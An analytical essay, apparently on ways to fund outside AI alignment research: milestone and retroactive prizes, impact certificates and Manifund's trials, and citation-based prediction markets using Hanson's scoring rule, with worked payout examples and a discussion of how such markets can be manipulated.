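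For 2026 the organisers added a contest in which an agent plays small video games and has to discover the goal for itself. The contest has two milestone prizes partway through, and contestants have to release their code to win one. The first closed on 30 June and was worth $37,500 in total, with Tufa Labs, Reki and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad taking the top three places (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, 2026). The deadline for the second was 30 September.

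Reki and Murad both started from the organisers' published template. Murad built a system to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but the best-scoring run had it switched off. Murad also found that results on the public games did not predict the official score well. Because the official games were hidden, contestants evidently could not win by tuning their programs to examples they had already seen.

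Milestone prizes have the same advantages as staged payments for a bounty. They also have the same drawback when experts are the judges, because each milestone requires another round of judging. In a contest to explain why a model agrees with mistaken users, an expert who spent two hours on each of 100 papers would need another 200 hours at every milestone. The Alignment Research Center could easily add milestone prizes to its contest on estimating a network's output, because a program scores the entries.

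## How do retroactive prizes and impact certificates work, and why have they stayed small?

Retroactive prizes don't need a set question or a deadline. The Corrigibility Research Fund has tried them on a small scale for research on AI systems that accept human correction.

Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, manages the fund as a volunteer. It paid $27,000 for existing work in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, counts about two dozen winners in roughly a dozen teams, so the average was about $3,100 per researcher, or $6,250 per team. Rubi Hudson won $14,000 for a way of altering an AI system's goal so that the system accepts later changes to it. Harms thought Hudson's work was perhaps the clearest advance among the past year's publications, but didn't regard any of them as a huge leap.

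Researchers didn't have to apply, because Harms watches LessWrong and other places where they post their work. Anyone can also email a suggestion, but some time after the July awards, only three emails about prizes had arrived. Harms passed over Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, John Wentworth and several other established figures so that a modest sum would go to people who hadn't yet "made it". A professor who was new to the subject could still win.

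A stranger can therefore win without a proposal or a reference, which makes this the easiest form of pull funding to enter, but also the hardest to plan around. Harms is the fund's only manager and had never made grants before, according to *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. The awards reflect one person's opinion, and Harms asked readers not to take their exact sizes too seriously. Winners also had to cover their own costs, or find someone else who would, before they knew they would be paid. The fund makes grants for people who can't do that, but *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that only eight of over 100 applicants got one in the first round.

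### Can a late prize cause new work?

The fund can't have caused most of the work it has rewarded so far. Hudson's paper appeared in October 2025, before the fund existed. The fund's prizes will prompt new research only if people come to expect further prizes. Harms hopes to make them "regular, predictable, and large" if donors keep supporting the fund.

The fund has made a reasonable start. It promised $40,000 for September and paid $48,000, and Harms hopes to pay over $60,000 in December 2026. The same work can win more than once, possibly in later years, so a researcher has some reason to finish a project that will miss this year's awards. But *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* warns that the fund may not last, so anyone who starts a long project in the hope of a prize takes the risk that the donors will lose interest.

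In the meantime, much of the money will probably go to work that would have happened anyway. If four-fifths of it does, the sponsor spends $50,000 for every $10,000 that goes to work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Christiano answered the same objection to the AI Alignment Prize by saying that people should reliably be able to earn a living by doing good research, and that answer applies here too.

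The money can also support the winner's next project, so a retroactive prize can act like a small grant to someone who has already shown what they can do. At the MATS rate, $14,000 would pay for just over two months' work. That support matters more to a researcher with no salary than to a professor, which supports Harms's decision to pass over famous people. But a retroactive prize doesn't help a beginner who can't afford to finish a first paper.

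A sponsor could also make a prize more predictable by narrowing the group that can win it. For example, it could promise to reward the best work by last year's graduates of a particular fellowship. The graduates would know roughly how many rivals they had and who would be reading their work. This would exclude everyone the fellowship had rejected, but a sponsor could instead limit the prize to those applicants.

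### Paying for a hiring mistake

*Retrospective Employment Bounties* proposes that an organisation that rejects an applicant for a research job should promise to pay them later if they do the research anyway and it turns out to be good enough that they should have got the job. Suppose the job pays $80,000 a year including benefits, and the employer thinks its weakest hire has a 50% chance of producing work of a certain quality. The employer then spends $160,000 on such hires for each success, on average, so it should be willing to pay a rejected applicant $160,000 for work just as good.

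A rejected applicant with a 50% chance of success would earn $80,000 on average, the same as an employee. With a 30% chance, the average falls to $48,000. The promise should therefore appeal most to people with good reason to think the employer underrated them. Employers surely make such mistakes, since applications to MATS predicted mentors' later ratings poorly. Overconfident applicants would also try, and some would waste a year trying to prove the employer wrong.

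This arrangement appeals to outside researchers because the employer has already said what it wants. An applicant who has read the job advertisement and sat the interview knows much more about how the employer will judge their work than someone hoping to impress Harms. The employer also saves the cost of managing the researcher. But the applicant still has to live for a year without pay, and two rejected applicants might produce the same result and both expect the money.

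One person who had worked on hiring in this area worried about creating "pseudo-employees" with unclear legal status. Research charities rarely keep spare money for such payments, so they would have to ask a donor for perhaps $160,000 to pay somebody they had turned down. This person usually told promising independent researchers to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund instead, so the bounty would matter only if the fund had rejected them too.

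The employer would also have a conflict of interest, because it would have to decide that it had made a mistake and then pay double for it. An outside donor could cover the cost, as the proposal suggests, and should probably choose the judge as well.

### Selling a share in advance

Impact certificates are meant to cover researchers' living costs by bringing in an investor. Christiano proposed them in 2014, and in 2015 he and Katja Grace tried a small version called the Impact Purchase, buying certificates for work already done. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for funding shared software retroactively, partly because people agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be.

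The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same case in *Impact Markets*, using penicillin as an obvious success and flying cars as an obvious failure. Most alignment research is harder to classify as either. A paper on corrigibility may look valuable a year later without anyone knowing whether it will make an advanced system safer.

Suppose a project costs $10,000, including the researcher's pay, and has a 30% chance of being worth $50,000. An investor pays the $10,000 in return for 70% of the certificate. If the project succeeds and a funder buys the certificate at full value, the investor receives $35,000, so the average payout is $10,500. The researcher has no costs to cover and makes $4,500 on average from the remaining 30% of the certificate.

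An average profit of $500 is small for a bet that fails seven times in ten, and the investor may have to wait a year for it. An investor who wanted a 10% return for the wait would need 73% of the certificate. If they also saw a one-in-five chance that the funder wouldn't pay for a successful project, the original 70% share would be worth only $8,400 on average.

| Investor's confidence that the funder will pay for a success | Average payout on the whole certificate | Share needed to break even | Share needed for a 10% return |
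|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15,000 | 67% | 73% |
| 90% | $13,500 | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | $12,000 | 83% | 92% |
| 70% | $10,500 | 95% | more than the whole |
| 60% | $9,000 | more than the whole | more than the whole |

An investor who doubts the funder demands a bigger share of the certificate, which leaves less money for the researcher. If the investor's confidence is below two-thirds, they would lose money on average even if they owned the whole certificate, so the project doesn't happen. The investor may also doubt that an unknown researcher has a 30% chance, and has no more information about strangers than a grantmaker would.

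Investors have good reason to doubt that a funder will still be around to buy their certificates. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large philanthropic funder, gave $500,000 to the charity that became Manifund. By the end of that year, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund had gone bankrupt and the fund had closed. An investor who had bought certificates hoping to sell them to the fund would have lost that buyer, however good the projects were.

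A funder could remove most of this risk by putting the money in a separate account at the start and publishing the rules for releasing it. Publishing amounts and dates, as the Corrigibility Research Fund did, is easier and removes some of the risk. With either approach, investors still have to guess what the judges will like.

The Corrigibility Research Fund says it especially wants researchers and investors to form partnerships of this kind, but its prizes are too small to support many of them. An investor who put $10,000 into a project would lose money on the average team award of $6,250, even if the project were certain to win. To break even on that investment with a prize the size of Hudson's, an investor who owned the whole certificate would need a 71% chance of winning. A second prize in a later year would improve the odds, but investors can't count on one yet.

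### What does the funder gain?

A funder who pays full value for a successful project keeps none of the gain. Ten projects like the one above cost $100,000 and produce $150,000 of value on average. A grantmaker who could pick the same ten would pay $100,000 for them, and a retroactive funder would pay $150,000. The investors and researchers receive the $50,000 difference.

Certificates benefit the funder only if investors choose projects better than the funder could. If only 15% of the grantmaker's own choices succeeded, $100,000 in grants would produce $75,000 of value, and paying the full price for proven successes would be better. In this example, the two methods break even when 20% of the grantmaker's choices succeed. A funder with good judgement and plenty of time therefore has little reason to use the market.

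The funder could keep part of the gain by announcing that it will pay, say, 80% of what it thinks a project is worth. In the example, investors would then need 83% of the certificate to break even, the same share as if there were a one-in-five chance that the funder wouldn't pay. The discount would leave the researcher with less, and some worthwhile projects would no longer attract an investor.

Manifund, an online funding platform, tells investors that for legal reasons they can use profits from its certificates only for donations. Funders might not mind paying successful investors, who would then have more to give to other causes. But the rule gives people who want to make money little reason to invest, and certificates were supposed to attract them.

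### Two trials on Manifund

Austin Chen co-founded Manifund to create impact markets, and he and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of the site in less than two weeks. In 2023 Alexander paid for a round of small grants there for forecasting projects, run as an impact market through the blog Astral Codex Ten. Researchers sold shares in their projects and worked for several months, and then Alexander, Chen and other judges decided what the results were worth.

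One of the more successful projects was an app that calculates how much to bet on a prediction market. Its maker, William, kept 25% of the certificate and sold the rest to six investors for $4,000. *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that the judges' valuation made the investors' share worth $6,900 and William's $2,300. Chen, a judge in the round, also owned some of the certificate, which Alexander acknowledged was awkward.

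The round as a whole did much worse. Investors put in about $34,000, of which $8,000 went to a plan to subsidise trading on the prediction market Polymarket. Chen pointed out that a relative of that project's founder had supplied 93% of the $8,000. Excluding that project, investors paid about $26,000 for work that the judges valued at between $21,000 and $31,000. That is between 19% less and 19% more than they paid, and the founders still owned part of the work, so investors received little for the risk they took.

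The judges disagreed with many of the investors' choices, which Alexander found damning. A reader suggested that judges publish their first impressions of each proposal, so that investors could avoid projects the judges would never like. Alexander replied that this was feasible for the 18 projects in the round, but that an earlier grants round had drawn 500, and commenting on that many would take longer than choosing the winners. Another suggestion was to charge investors for the judges' impressions, so that judges would write only the ones worth the effort.

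Alexander hoped that a mature market would have many buyers with different tastes. Investors could then rely on their own view of what was useful, because some buyer would probably agree. With only one small group of judges, investors were mostly predicting the opinions of people who could have given them at the start.

The judges also disagreed with one another. One valued a project to build an impact market at $50,000, though Chen thought it had produced little more than design mock-ups and some code. The defence was that the project had a 5% to 10% chance of being worth over $1 million. That estimate may be sensible, but retroactive funding was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

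Six months or so was too short to avoid this. Alexander rated one project highly because it had taught a class of sixty people for a year, though nobody could know yet what the students would do with what they learned. He compared the purchase to buying out a start-up's first investors while the company is still growing. The short wait let people learn from the trial quickly, but a market that pays out early will favor projects that look good early, so alignment theory would do badly in it.

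Small sums caused trouble for the researchers too. One who had received $540 hadn't released any of the promised code, data or paper by the time of judging, and admitted overestimating how much working time the money could buy. Another set the minimum price too high and raised nothing. A third sold an entire project for what looked in hindsight like too little. A newcomer who is good at research may be bad at pricing it, which they wouldn't have to do for a grant.

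Manifund rated its work on certificates 7 out of 10 in its review of 2023, while Chen rated the forecasting round 6. A second market in 2024 covered proposals to Alexander's main grants programme. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* lists four institutions as potential buyers, including the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which usually gives out $1 million to $3 million a year. These institutions hadn't promised to buy anything, so investors still had to guess how much money their projects might receive.

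Halfway through, the 2024 market was attracting less attention than Manifund had hoped. Manifund invited people to apply for $500 each to invest in the certificates. This may have been a good way to find people with judgement, but Manifund was now providing money that the market was meant to raise from investors.

### Why small trials don't pay

In 2026, Chen offered a conference session on the future of impact markets. Chen reported later that year that nobody had signed up, even though the conference's speakers included Christiano, Alexander and other supporters of the idea.

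Manifund had planned to prove the value of certificates through small demonstrations, but Chen concluded that certificates aren't worth the complication at that scale. Few people can judge an early project the way a good start-up investor would, and coordinating them with researchers and later funders takes a lot of work. Someone might spend ten hours studying a project. At $50 an hour, that work costs $500, which is an eighth of a $4,000 investment but a far smaller share of a $400,000 one.

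Taxes make certificates even less attractive to investors. A reader of Alexander's results who paid a marginal tax rate of about 50% noted that each dollar given to an ordinary charity cost only about 50 cents. Buying certificates brought no such tax break, so an investor who mainly wanted to do good had to believe that the market was far better than donating.

The timing also worked against Manifund. After the 2023 investors chose their projects, its staff had little to do until the judging six months later. In that gap they started a programme that gives budgets to part-time grantmakers, and then an open call for ordinary grant applications. These now make up most of Manifund's business. Grants had willing donors and produced visible results within weeks.

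Chen still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate large-scale charity, and thinks language models could make projects cheaper to value. Manifund now plans to begin with imaginary money and published estimates of which funders do the most good. If donors come to trust the estimates, some may eventually base payments on them. Chen also suggested, perhaps only half joking, that the final buyer of impact would probably be God or a future aligned superintelligence, though investors who need income would prefer a buyer who can pay them now.

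For many projects, Chen now recommends setting up an ordinary company. Investors can buy shares in it, and a large funder that likes the results can pay it a prize or buy shares at a higher price. The law already settles who owns what and who gets paid, so nobody has to invent a new kind of certificate. This doesn't help the many AI safety groups that are already charities, including METR and MATS, because a charity can't sell shares.

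A company doesn't suit most outside researchers either. Setting one up for a single paper would require registration and accounts, which could use up a good part of a $5,000 investment. Its shares would normally also cover the researcher's later work through the company, while a certificate covers one project. A short contract giving the investor part of any prize for a named piece of work would probably be enough, and it would work for the Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes without a market. Companies make more sense for a team that expects to produce several results and hire people.

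### Nobody charges the investor for harm

Scale could also increase the incentive to fund harmful projects. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2022 that impact markets could reward projects that anyone could see were harmful on average. A certificate's price can't fall below zero, so investors share in the gains from a risky project but don't pay for any damage it does.

For example, suppose a project to publish a new training method costs $30,000. It has a 50% chance of making models safer, which would be worth $100,000, and a 50% chance of mainly helping developers build dangerous systems sooner, which would do $200,000 of harm. On average, it does $50,000 of net harm. But its certificate is worth $100,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, so an investor who pays the project's full cost in exchange for the whole certificate makes $20,000 on average.

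Grantmakers don't pay for the harm they cause either, but they usually care about it and can refuse a harmful project at the start. In an impact market, an investor who may care only about profit makes that first decision. Outside researchers would be especially vulnerable to bad advice from such an investor, because many have no senior colleague to warn them that their results could be dangerous.

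A retroactive funder could respond by paying for a project's expected value when it began, including the possible harm. It would then refuse to buy the certificate in this example even if everything had gone well, and investors who knew this would avoid it. But the funder would have to work out what people could reasonably have predicted, which is much harder than seeing what worked and removes a good part of the advantage that Alexander described.

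A simpler rule is to exclude some kinds of work. The Corrigibility Research Fund won't pay for research that it expects to notably speed up AI capabilities. But people disagree about which work is harmful. A commenter on the fund's announcement argued that corrigibility research was dangerous because an obedient superintelligence could give a small group enormous power. Harms disagreed, but had already set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility.

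One careful funder can enforce such a rule in its own market. Enforcement would be harder with many buyers, as Alexander hopes for, because an investor in a harmful project would need to find only one who ignored the harm. Some supporters of impact markets have therefore proposed starting with small, closed trials among well-informed people. These trials would limit the damage, but they would also have the high costs and tiny payments that led Chen to give up on small demonstrations.

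## How would a market on future citations pay a researcher?

Impact certificates need a panel to decide what a finished project was worth. Kane's citation market would leave most of that decision to other researchers, who would make it by choosing which papers to cite. Replying to a sceptical reader, Kane admitted not finding the idea very convincing either, but said that checking answers was a big enough problem to justify suggesting an alternative.

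For the question about the language model that agrees with mistaken users, the sponsor opens a market on whether a paper answering it will have at least ten citations by the end of next year. A YES contract pays $1 if a paper does, and a NO contract pays $1 if none does. One of the two always pays, so a pair is worth $1. If YES costs 10 cents and NO costs 90, the prices imply a 10% chance of success.

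### Betting at a fixed price

The sponsor puts up $9,000 to buy 10,000 NO contracts at 90 cents each. Meanwhile, a researcher works on the question and finishes a paper. Shortly before posting it, the researcher takes the other side of the bet by buying 10,000 YES contracts for $1,000. The exchange holds the combined $10,000 until the deadline.

If the paper reaches ten citations, the researcher collects $10,000, a profit of $9,000. If it doesn't, the sponsor collects the $10,000 and makes $1,000. If nobody takes the bet, the sponsor keeps its $9,000.

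With a 10% chance of success, the researcher would on average recover the stake but earn nothing for the work. To average the MATS rate of $6,400 a month, the researcher would need a 74% chance of success if the paper took one month. If it took three months, even certain success would pay less than half that rate.

The 10-cent price can be fair to other traders and still profitable for the author. Suppose the chance that anyone will answer the question in time is 20%, and half of all good answers reach ten citations. An outsider would value YES at 10 cents. The author knows that an answer exists, so would value it at 50 cents and make $4,000 on average from the bet. Someone whose weak paper has a 5% chance of reaching ten citations would lose $500 on average, so the stake should discourage bad submissions before anybody has to read them.

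A higher price requires a bigger stake for the same profit. To make a profit of B at a price of p, the researcher has to stake B × p/(1 − p). At 50 cents, a $9,000 profit would require a $9,000 stake.

### A market maker that raises its price

The sponsor could also let the price move as people trade. The economist Robin Hanson designed a way to do this with a scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to what happened. The logarithmic version pays b × ln(r), plus a constant, where r is that probability and b is a sum the sponsor chooses. Forecasters make the most on average by reporting what they believe.

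Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned this into a market. Anyone can replace the current probability with their own, provided they pay the previous forecaster what the rule owes them. Somebody who moves the probability of YES from p to q therefore receives

b × ln(q/p) if the answer is YES, and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is NO.

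When q is higher than p, the second amount is negative, and the trader must deposit it in advance. In practice a computer program takes the other side of every trade, so the author doesn't need to find anyone willing to bet on NO.

With b at $3,000, an author who moves the price from 5% to 80% deposits $4,674. If YES wins, the author gets this back plus $8,318. In effect, the author buys 12,992 YES contracts at an average of 36 cents, because the price rises with each purchase. The break-even chance is therefore 36%, much higher than in the fixed-price example.

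An author who believes the chance is 80% should stop buying when the price reaches that level, since any further contracts would cost more than they are worth. The average profit is then $5,719, which is less than a month's pay at the MATS rate, and the author has to wait for the citations.

The sponsor can lose at most $8,987, however many people trade. If its opening estimate of 5% is right, it will lose at most $596 on average, because it will usually pay out very little. The forum post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* describes b as the price the sponsor pays for information. A sponsor that cared more about a question would choose a larger b, but the author would then need a larger deposit to move the price as far.

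An author with little money can still do fairly well, because the first contracts are the cheapest.

| Author's trade | Loss if NO wins | Profit if YES wins | Average profit at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the price from 5% to 80% | $4,674 | $8,318 | $5,719 |
| Has only $1,000, so stops at 32% | $1,000 | $5,562 | $4,250 |
| Moves it from 40% to 80%, after somebody else has bought | $3,296 | $2,079 | $1,004 |

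With $1,000, the author gets about three-quarters of the possible average profit, so the deposit is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, though the author also needs savings to live on while doing the research. An early buyer is a much bigger problem, because losing the cheapest contracts to one cuts the author's average profit by more than four-fifths.

### Hanson's original markets

Hanson had proposed funding research through markets long before he published this rule. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), he imagines a foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle, and spends millions subsidising markets on the answer. A laboratory sees odds of about 5% that the mass is above a certain value and spends roughly $300,000 over three years measuring it.

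The result makes a high mass very unlikely. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes the result, and spends a few months persuading other traders. It then begins to sell its bets and makes $400,000. The foundation has paid for the measurement without choosing who would do it. The abstract of the journal version, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), presents this as an advantage, since patrons can choose questions without choosing people or methods.

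Hanson (1995), in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, calls the market maker's money an "information prize". It goes to whoever first brings relevant information, and several people can share it. He accepts that somebody has to bear the risk of slow and uncertain research, and prefers that large laboratories that can raise capital do so. In the neutrino story, the laboratory can pay its two researchers fixed salaries. An outside researcher would have to fund the work and bear the risk as well as do the research.

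The laboratory also gets its money without waiting for a final verdict. An author in a citation market could try to do the same by selling early. Suppose the author spends $1,000 moving the price to 32%, then publishes, and other traders like the paper enough to push the price to 80%. The author could sell everything back to the market maker for $3,716, a certain profit of $2,716. Waiting would bring $4,250 on average, but an author who needs the money sooner might reasonably take the smaller sum. This works only if other people read the paper and bet on it.

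The larger difference is that Hanson's market pays according to the neutrino's actual mass, while a citation market pays according to what other researchers choose to cite. Hanson complained that academic institutions reward people for being popular instead of being right, and a citation market partly does the same.

A sponsor could stay closer to Hanson's idea by running a market on whether an independent team will reproduce a result. *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports that a prediction market predicted very well which of 21 social science studies would replicate. But somebody has to pay for the replication, an expense Kane's version avoids.

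### Traders who can change the result

Hanson thought bets on basic questions about nature were fairly safe from manipulation, since nobody can change a neutrino's mass to win a bet. Citations are much easier to manipulate, because an author can arrange to be cited.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then each casts a vote. The contract pays the average of the two votes. For a citation market, we can think of each vote as a decision whether to cite the paper.

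Once Alice has pushed the price above one half, she gains by voting YES whatever she privately believes. If she expects Bob to trade too, she sets a price that leaves him enough profit to join her. Under the logarithmic rule, that price is 80% (or 20% if they are betting on NO). The price then reveals almost nothing about what they know.

If Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market and vote honestly, Alice's price reveals her information. But this condition can be very hard to meet: in one example with a different scoring rule, the chance that Bob trades has to be below 5%. A real paper has more than two possible citers, so each has less control over the outcome. Still, a specialised alignment paper that needs ten citations is closer to this two-person model than an election is.

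The all-or-nothing target makes the problem worse. An author who holds 12,992 YES contracts and has nine citations would gain $12,992 from a tenth, which a friend could add in a footnote. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies similar behaviour in very short-term markets on asset prices, where traders holding a contract buy or sell the underlying asset just before the deadline. This is profitable whenever the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of moving the price.

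The rules could exclude citations by the author, co-authors and recent collaborators, and count only papers at named conferences and journals. They could also pay less for each citation, with the tenth worth no more than the fourth. These rules would make cheating less profitable, but a judge would still struggle to recognise citations made as favours between acquaintances. Strict rules might also hurt an outside researcher whose first honest citations came from blog posts or obscure workshops.

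Somebody who bets on NO has the opposite incentive, to keep citations down. In the fixed-price example, the tenth citation costs the sponsor $10,000. If the sponsor is an AI company asking about its own models, its researchers may be the people most likely to use the answer. They could leave out an optional citation without doing anything obviously dishonest, because the omission would look much like an oversight.

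To avoid this, the sponsor could give the money to an independent organisation at the start and let it spend any surplus on other questions. Other traders could still buy NO and then disparage the paper. This can be useful, because a critic who found a real error could buy NO and then publish the criticism. An ordinary bounty gives nobody a financial reason to look for such errors after the sponsor has paid.

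### Other people can buy first

The market pays whoever holds YES contracts, whether or not they wrote the paper. *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets* (Alexander, 2022) describes a shared house whose residents bet on whether someone would clean up the backyard. They hoped that someone would buy YES, do the work and take the winnings. Alexander considered this strictly worse than an ordinary bounty, because anyone who expected the work to happen could buy YES and share the winnings without helping, and anyone who had bet on NO had a reason to sabotage it.

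In a citation market, the author's colleagues have the best chance to buy early. *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports signs of informed trading on decentralised prediction markets, including around several OpenAI product launches, and notes that bans on insider trading don't fit these markets well. Deciding which trades to ban would be especially hard in a citation market, because the sponsor wants the author to trade on private information.

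An author could respond by showing nobody the draft, but that would be a bad choice for an outside researcher, who already has few people to ask for comments and most needs them before publication. The author could instead buy at the start of the project, but rivals could infer from the rising price that somebody was working on the question, and the money would be at risk for longer.

An author could also profit from a rival's work. If the market resolves YES when *any* paper answering the question reaches ten citations, someone who wrote a poor answer and bought YES gets paid when a better paper succeeds. Whoever wrote the better paper gets nothing if they couldn't afford a stake. A separate market for each paper would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which papers deserved one.

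The sponsor could reserve the YES side for an accepted paper's author. Nobody else could then buy first, but the arrangement would be closer to a bounty with a deposit and a citation target than to a market.

Alexander suggests one case where a market might work better than a bounty. A patient has a disease with a 25% chance of going away by itself, and doesn't want to reward a quack for a natural recovery. The patient could subsidise a market that starts at 25% and let doctors bet that the chance of recovery is higher.

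The same reasoning applies to work that would probably happen anyway. Suppose traders already see a 60% chance that some paper will answer the question and reach the target. With b at $3,000, an author who moves the price from 60% to 80% makes at most $863, compared with $8,318 for moving it from 5% to 80%. A bounty would pay the same in both cases. So if the starting price is about right, the market saves the most money on work that would have happened anyway.

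### Somebody still has to judge the paper

A citation count can't show whether a paper answers the question. A popular survey that mentions the model's agreeable behaviour in one paragraph could easily pass ten citations, so somebody has to rule that it doesn't count.

The market could still save a lot of expert time, because the judge needs to read only the papers that reach the target. If 100 people submit papers and five get ten citations, a judge who spends two hours on each of those five works ten hours instead of 200. This is the best practical argument for Kane's design. But an author may wait a year for the citations and then learn that the paper was never eligible. An early ruling would remove this risk, but then the judge would have to read all 100 papers.

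Even a ruling on a seemingly simple question can be disputed. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on settling prediction markets securely, cites a dispute on Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, about whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. There is far more room to argue about whether a paper has explained a model's behaviour.

Hanson suggested paying judges from the money in the market, and using a lottery when there was too little. Suppose a citation market has $1,000 in it, the rules allow a 10% fee, and a proper review costs $500. The organiser could gamble the $1,000 on a one-in-five chance of $5,000. If the gamble succeeds, the 10% fee pays for the review. Otherwise, all the contracts become worthless and no review is needed.

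This cuts the expected number of reviews by four-fifths without changing anyone's average winnings before fees. But an author with an excellent, well-cited paper would still get nothing four times out of five. That risk would be tolerable for a large laboratory with dozens of bets but not for an outsider with one paper.

### Few traders and locked-up money

A market on citations to a single paper would probably attract little interest. *How AI will save prediction markets* points out that people saving for the future avoid prediction markets, because traders can win only what others lose. Few people use them as insurance either. That leaves skilled traders and people betting for fun, and few people would bet on a technical question about a language model for fun.

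The market maker can still pay the author when nobody else trades, but then the price reflects only the author's opinion. An author might also push the price to 95% to make a paper look important, which might mislead some readers into citing it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a model in which manipulation can affect prices in both the short and long run.

One defence is to limit how much each person can bet. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt limited traders to a few thousand dollars each, which made it hard for any one trader to move prices much. In the example above, a $1,000 limit would keep the author from moving the price past 32% but preserve most of the average profit. The limit would have to apply to the author's friends as well.

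The wait for citations also keeps other traders away. Suppose YES costs 10 cents and a trader thinks it is worth only 5. Buying NO for 90 cents would pay 95 cents on average, a return of 5.6%. If the market took a year to settle and a safe bond paid 4%, few people would take the risk for the extra 1.6 percentage points.

Paying interest on bets could draw more money into markets that take years to settle. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, notes that the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have both started to do this. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders. When a market took two years to settle, these traders put 17% of their wealth into it without interest and 62% with interest. In markets that settled in four days, they put in 75%.

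Every model had to evaluate the bet, though, whereas real traders may never look at a market on an obscure paper. At 4%, a year's interest on the $4,674 deposit is $187, which is trivial to the author compared with the risk of losing the deposit.

### What the law allows

Hanson wrote in 1990 that betting markets on science questions appeared to be legal only in Great Britain. Large US exchanges now offer bets on many kinds of events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) explains that ordinary securities law doesn't cover most of these trades, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has authority over registered platforms. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) states that exchanges listing event contracts must meet the same substantive requirements as other derivatives exchanges.

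A sponsor with $9,000 therefore couldn't safely set up a website to take bets from Americans. It would need an existing exchange to list the question, and the exchange would earn very little from so few traders. The exchange might also hesitate to list a contract whose main buyer could influence the result.

The rules are still changing. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes a proposal to confirm that the CFTC, not the states, controls these markets. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, which could help investigators notice that an author's colleague had bought YES early. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) covers another rule, approved on 4 December. That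 rule is unlikely to have been aimed at academic citations, because the activities US law singles out for special scrutiny are ones such as terrorism, war and gaming.

### The closest trial

Nobody appears to have run a market that paid an author for reaching a citation target. The nearest example used play money to choose projects. In 2025 Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, wanted to pick three of nine research proposals for a mentoring programme in Cambridge. Its *AI Safety Research Futarchy* invited the public to bet on how well each proposal would do if chosen. One market for each proposal was on whether a resulting paper would get at least ten citations within a year.

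Geodesic planned to average the forecasts from several such markets, choose the best proposal in each of three groups, and cancel the bets on the rest. Participants had until about September 2026 to post a paper, so some citation markets may not settle until September 2027.

One reader worried that using forum votes as another measure of success would encourage people to manipulate the votes. Geodesic replied that neither mentors nor participants would gain anything extra from a high score, and that traders on opposite sides would have opposite incentives. It also promised to cancel any market that someone had seriously manipulated. Kane's proposal would remove the first protection by tying the author's pay to the score. The trial can show whether traders forecast citations well, but not how authors behave when citations are worth thousands of dollars to them.

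### Paying for citations directly

Hanson's 1990 paper mentions a simpler scheme, which J. Tsao had proposed the year before. Governments would pay private laboratories each time somebody cited a paper by one of their employees. A sponsor could adapt this by promising a researcher $900 for each of the first ten citations of an eligible paper they wrote.

The author would need no deposit, and nobody else could take the money by buying first. A paper with nine citations would earn $8,100 instead of nothing, and the first payment might arrive within months. The sponsor wouldn't need an exchange or other traders. It would still need a judge to decide which papers were eligible, and the author would still gain $900 from each citation a friend added as a favour.

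The author would lose the chance to sell early to other traders, and the sponsor would lose the forecast a busy market might provide, but neither is worth much if hardly anyone trades.

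## Do citations measure good research, and do they arrive in time?

A citation target helps a sponsor only if researchers tend to cite good work, and it helps a beginner only if they do so fairly soon. One commenter on Kane's post doubted both. They were a student who worked in mental health, ran alignment experiments at home and had recently published a first paper. They liked the idea of bounties, but thought that citations favour people already in academic networks and that a year's wait would be especially hard on someone trying to build momentum.

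### Do citations agree with expert opinion?

Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared citations with reviewers' scores for 15,002 accepted papers, most of them from two leading machine learning conferences. The correlation was 0.19 overall and only about 0.1 at NeurIPS. With a correlation of 0.19, the more cited of two randomly chosen papers would also have the higher reviewer score about 56% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

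Citations are only part of the reason for this, because reviewers often disagree and their scores are also a rough guide to quality. The comparison also leaves out rejected papers and papers with no citations, which are probably the easiest to tell apart from good ones. An open bounty would attract many weak entries, and citations might be better at separating those from the rest.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared citations with authors' rankings of their own submissions, for both accepted and rejected papers. Over 16 months, papers that their authors had ranked high gained on average 27.4 citations if accepted and 12.4 if rejected. Papers ranked low gained about half as many in each group. Citations grew at a fairly steady rate, so the one-year figures would be roughly three-quarters of these.

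| | Average citations in a year, if the authors ranked the paper high | If they ranked it low |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20.5 | 10.4 |
| Rejected | 9.3 | 4.8 |

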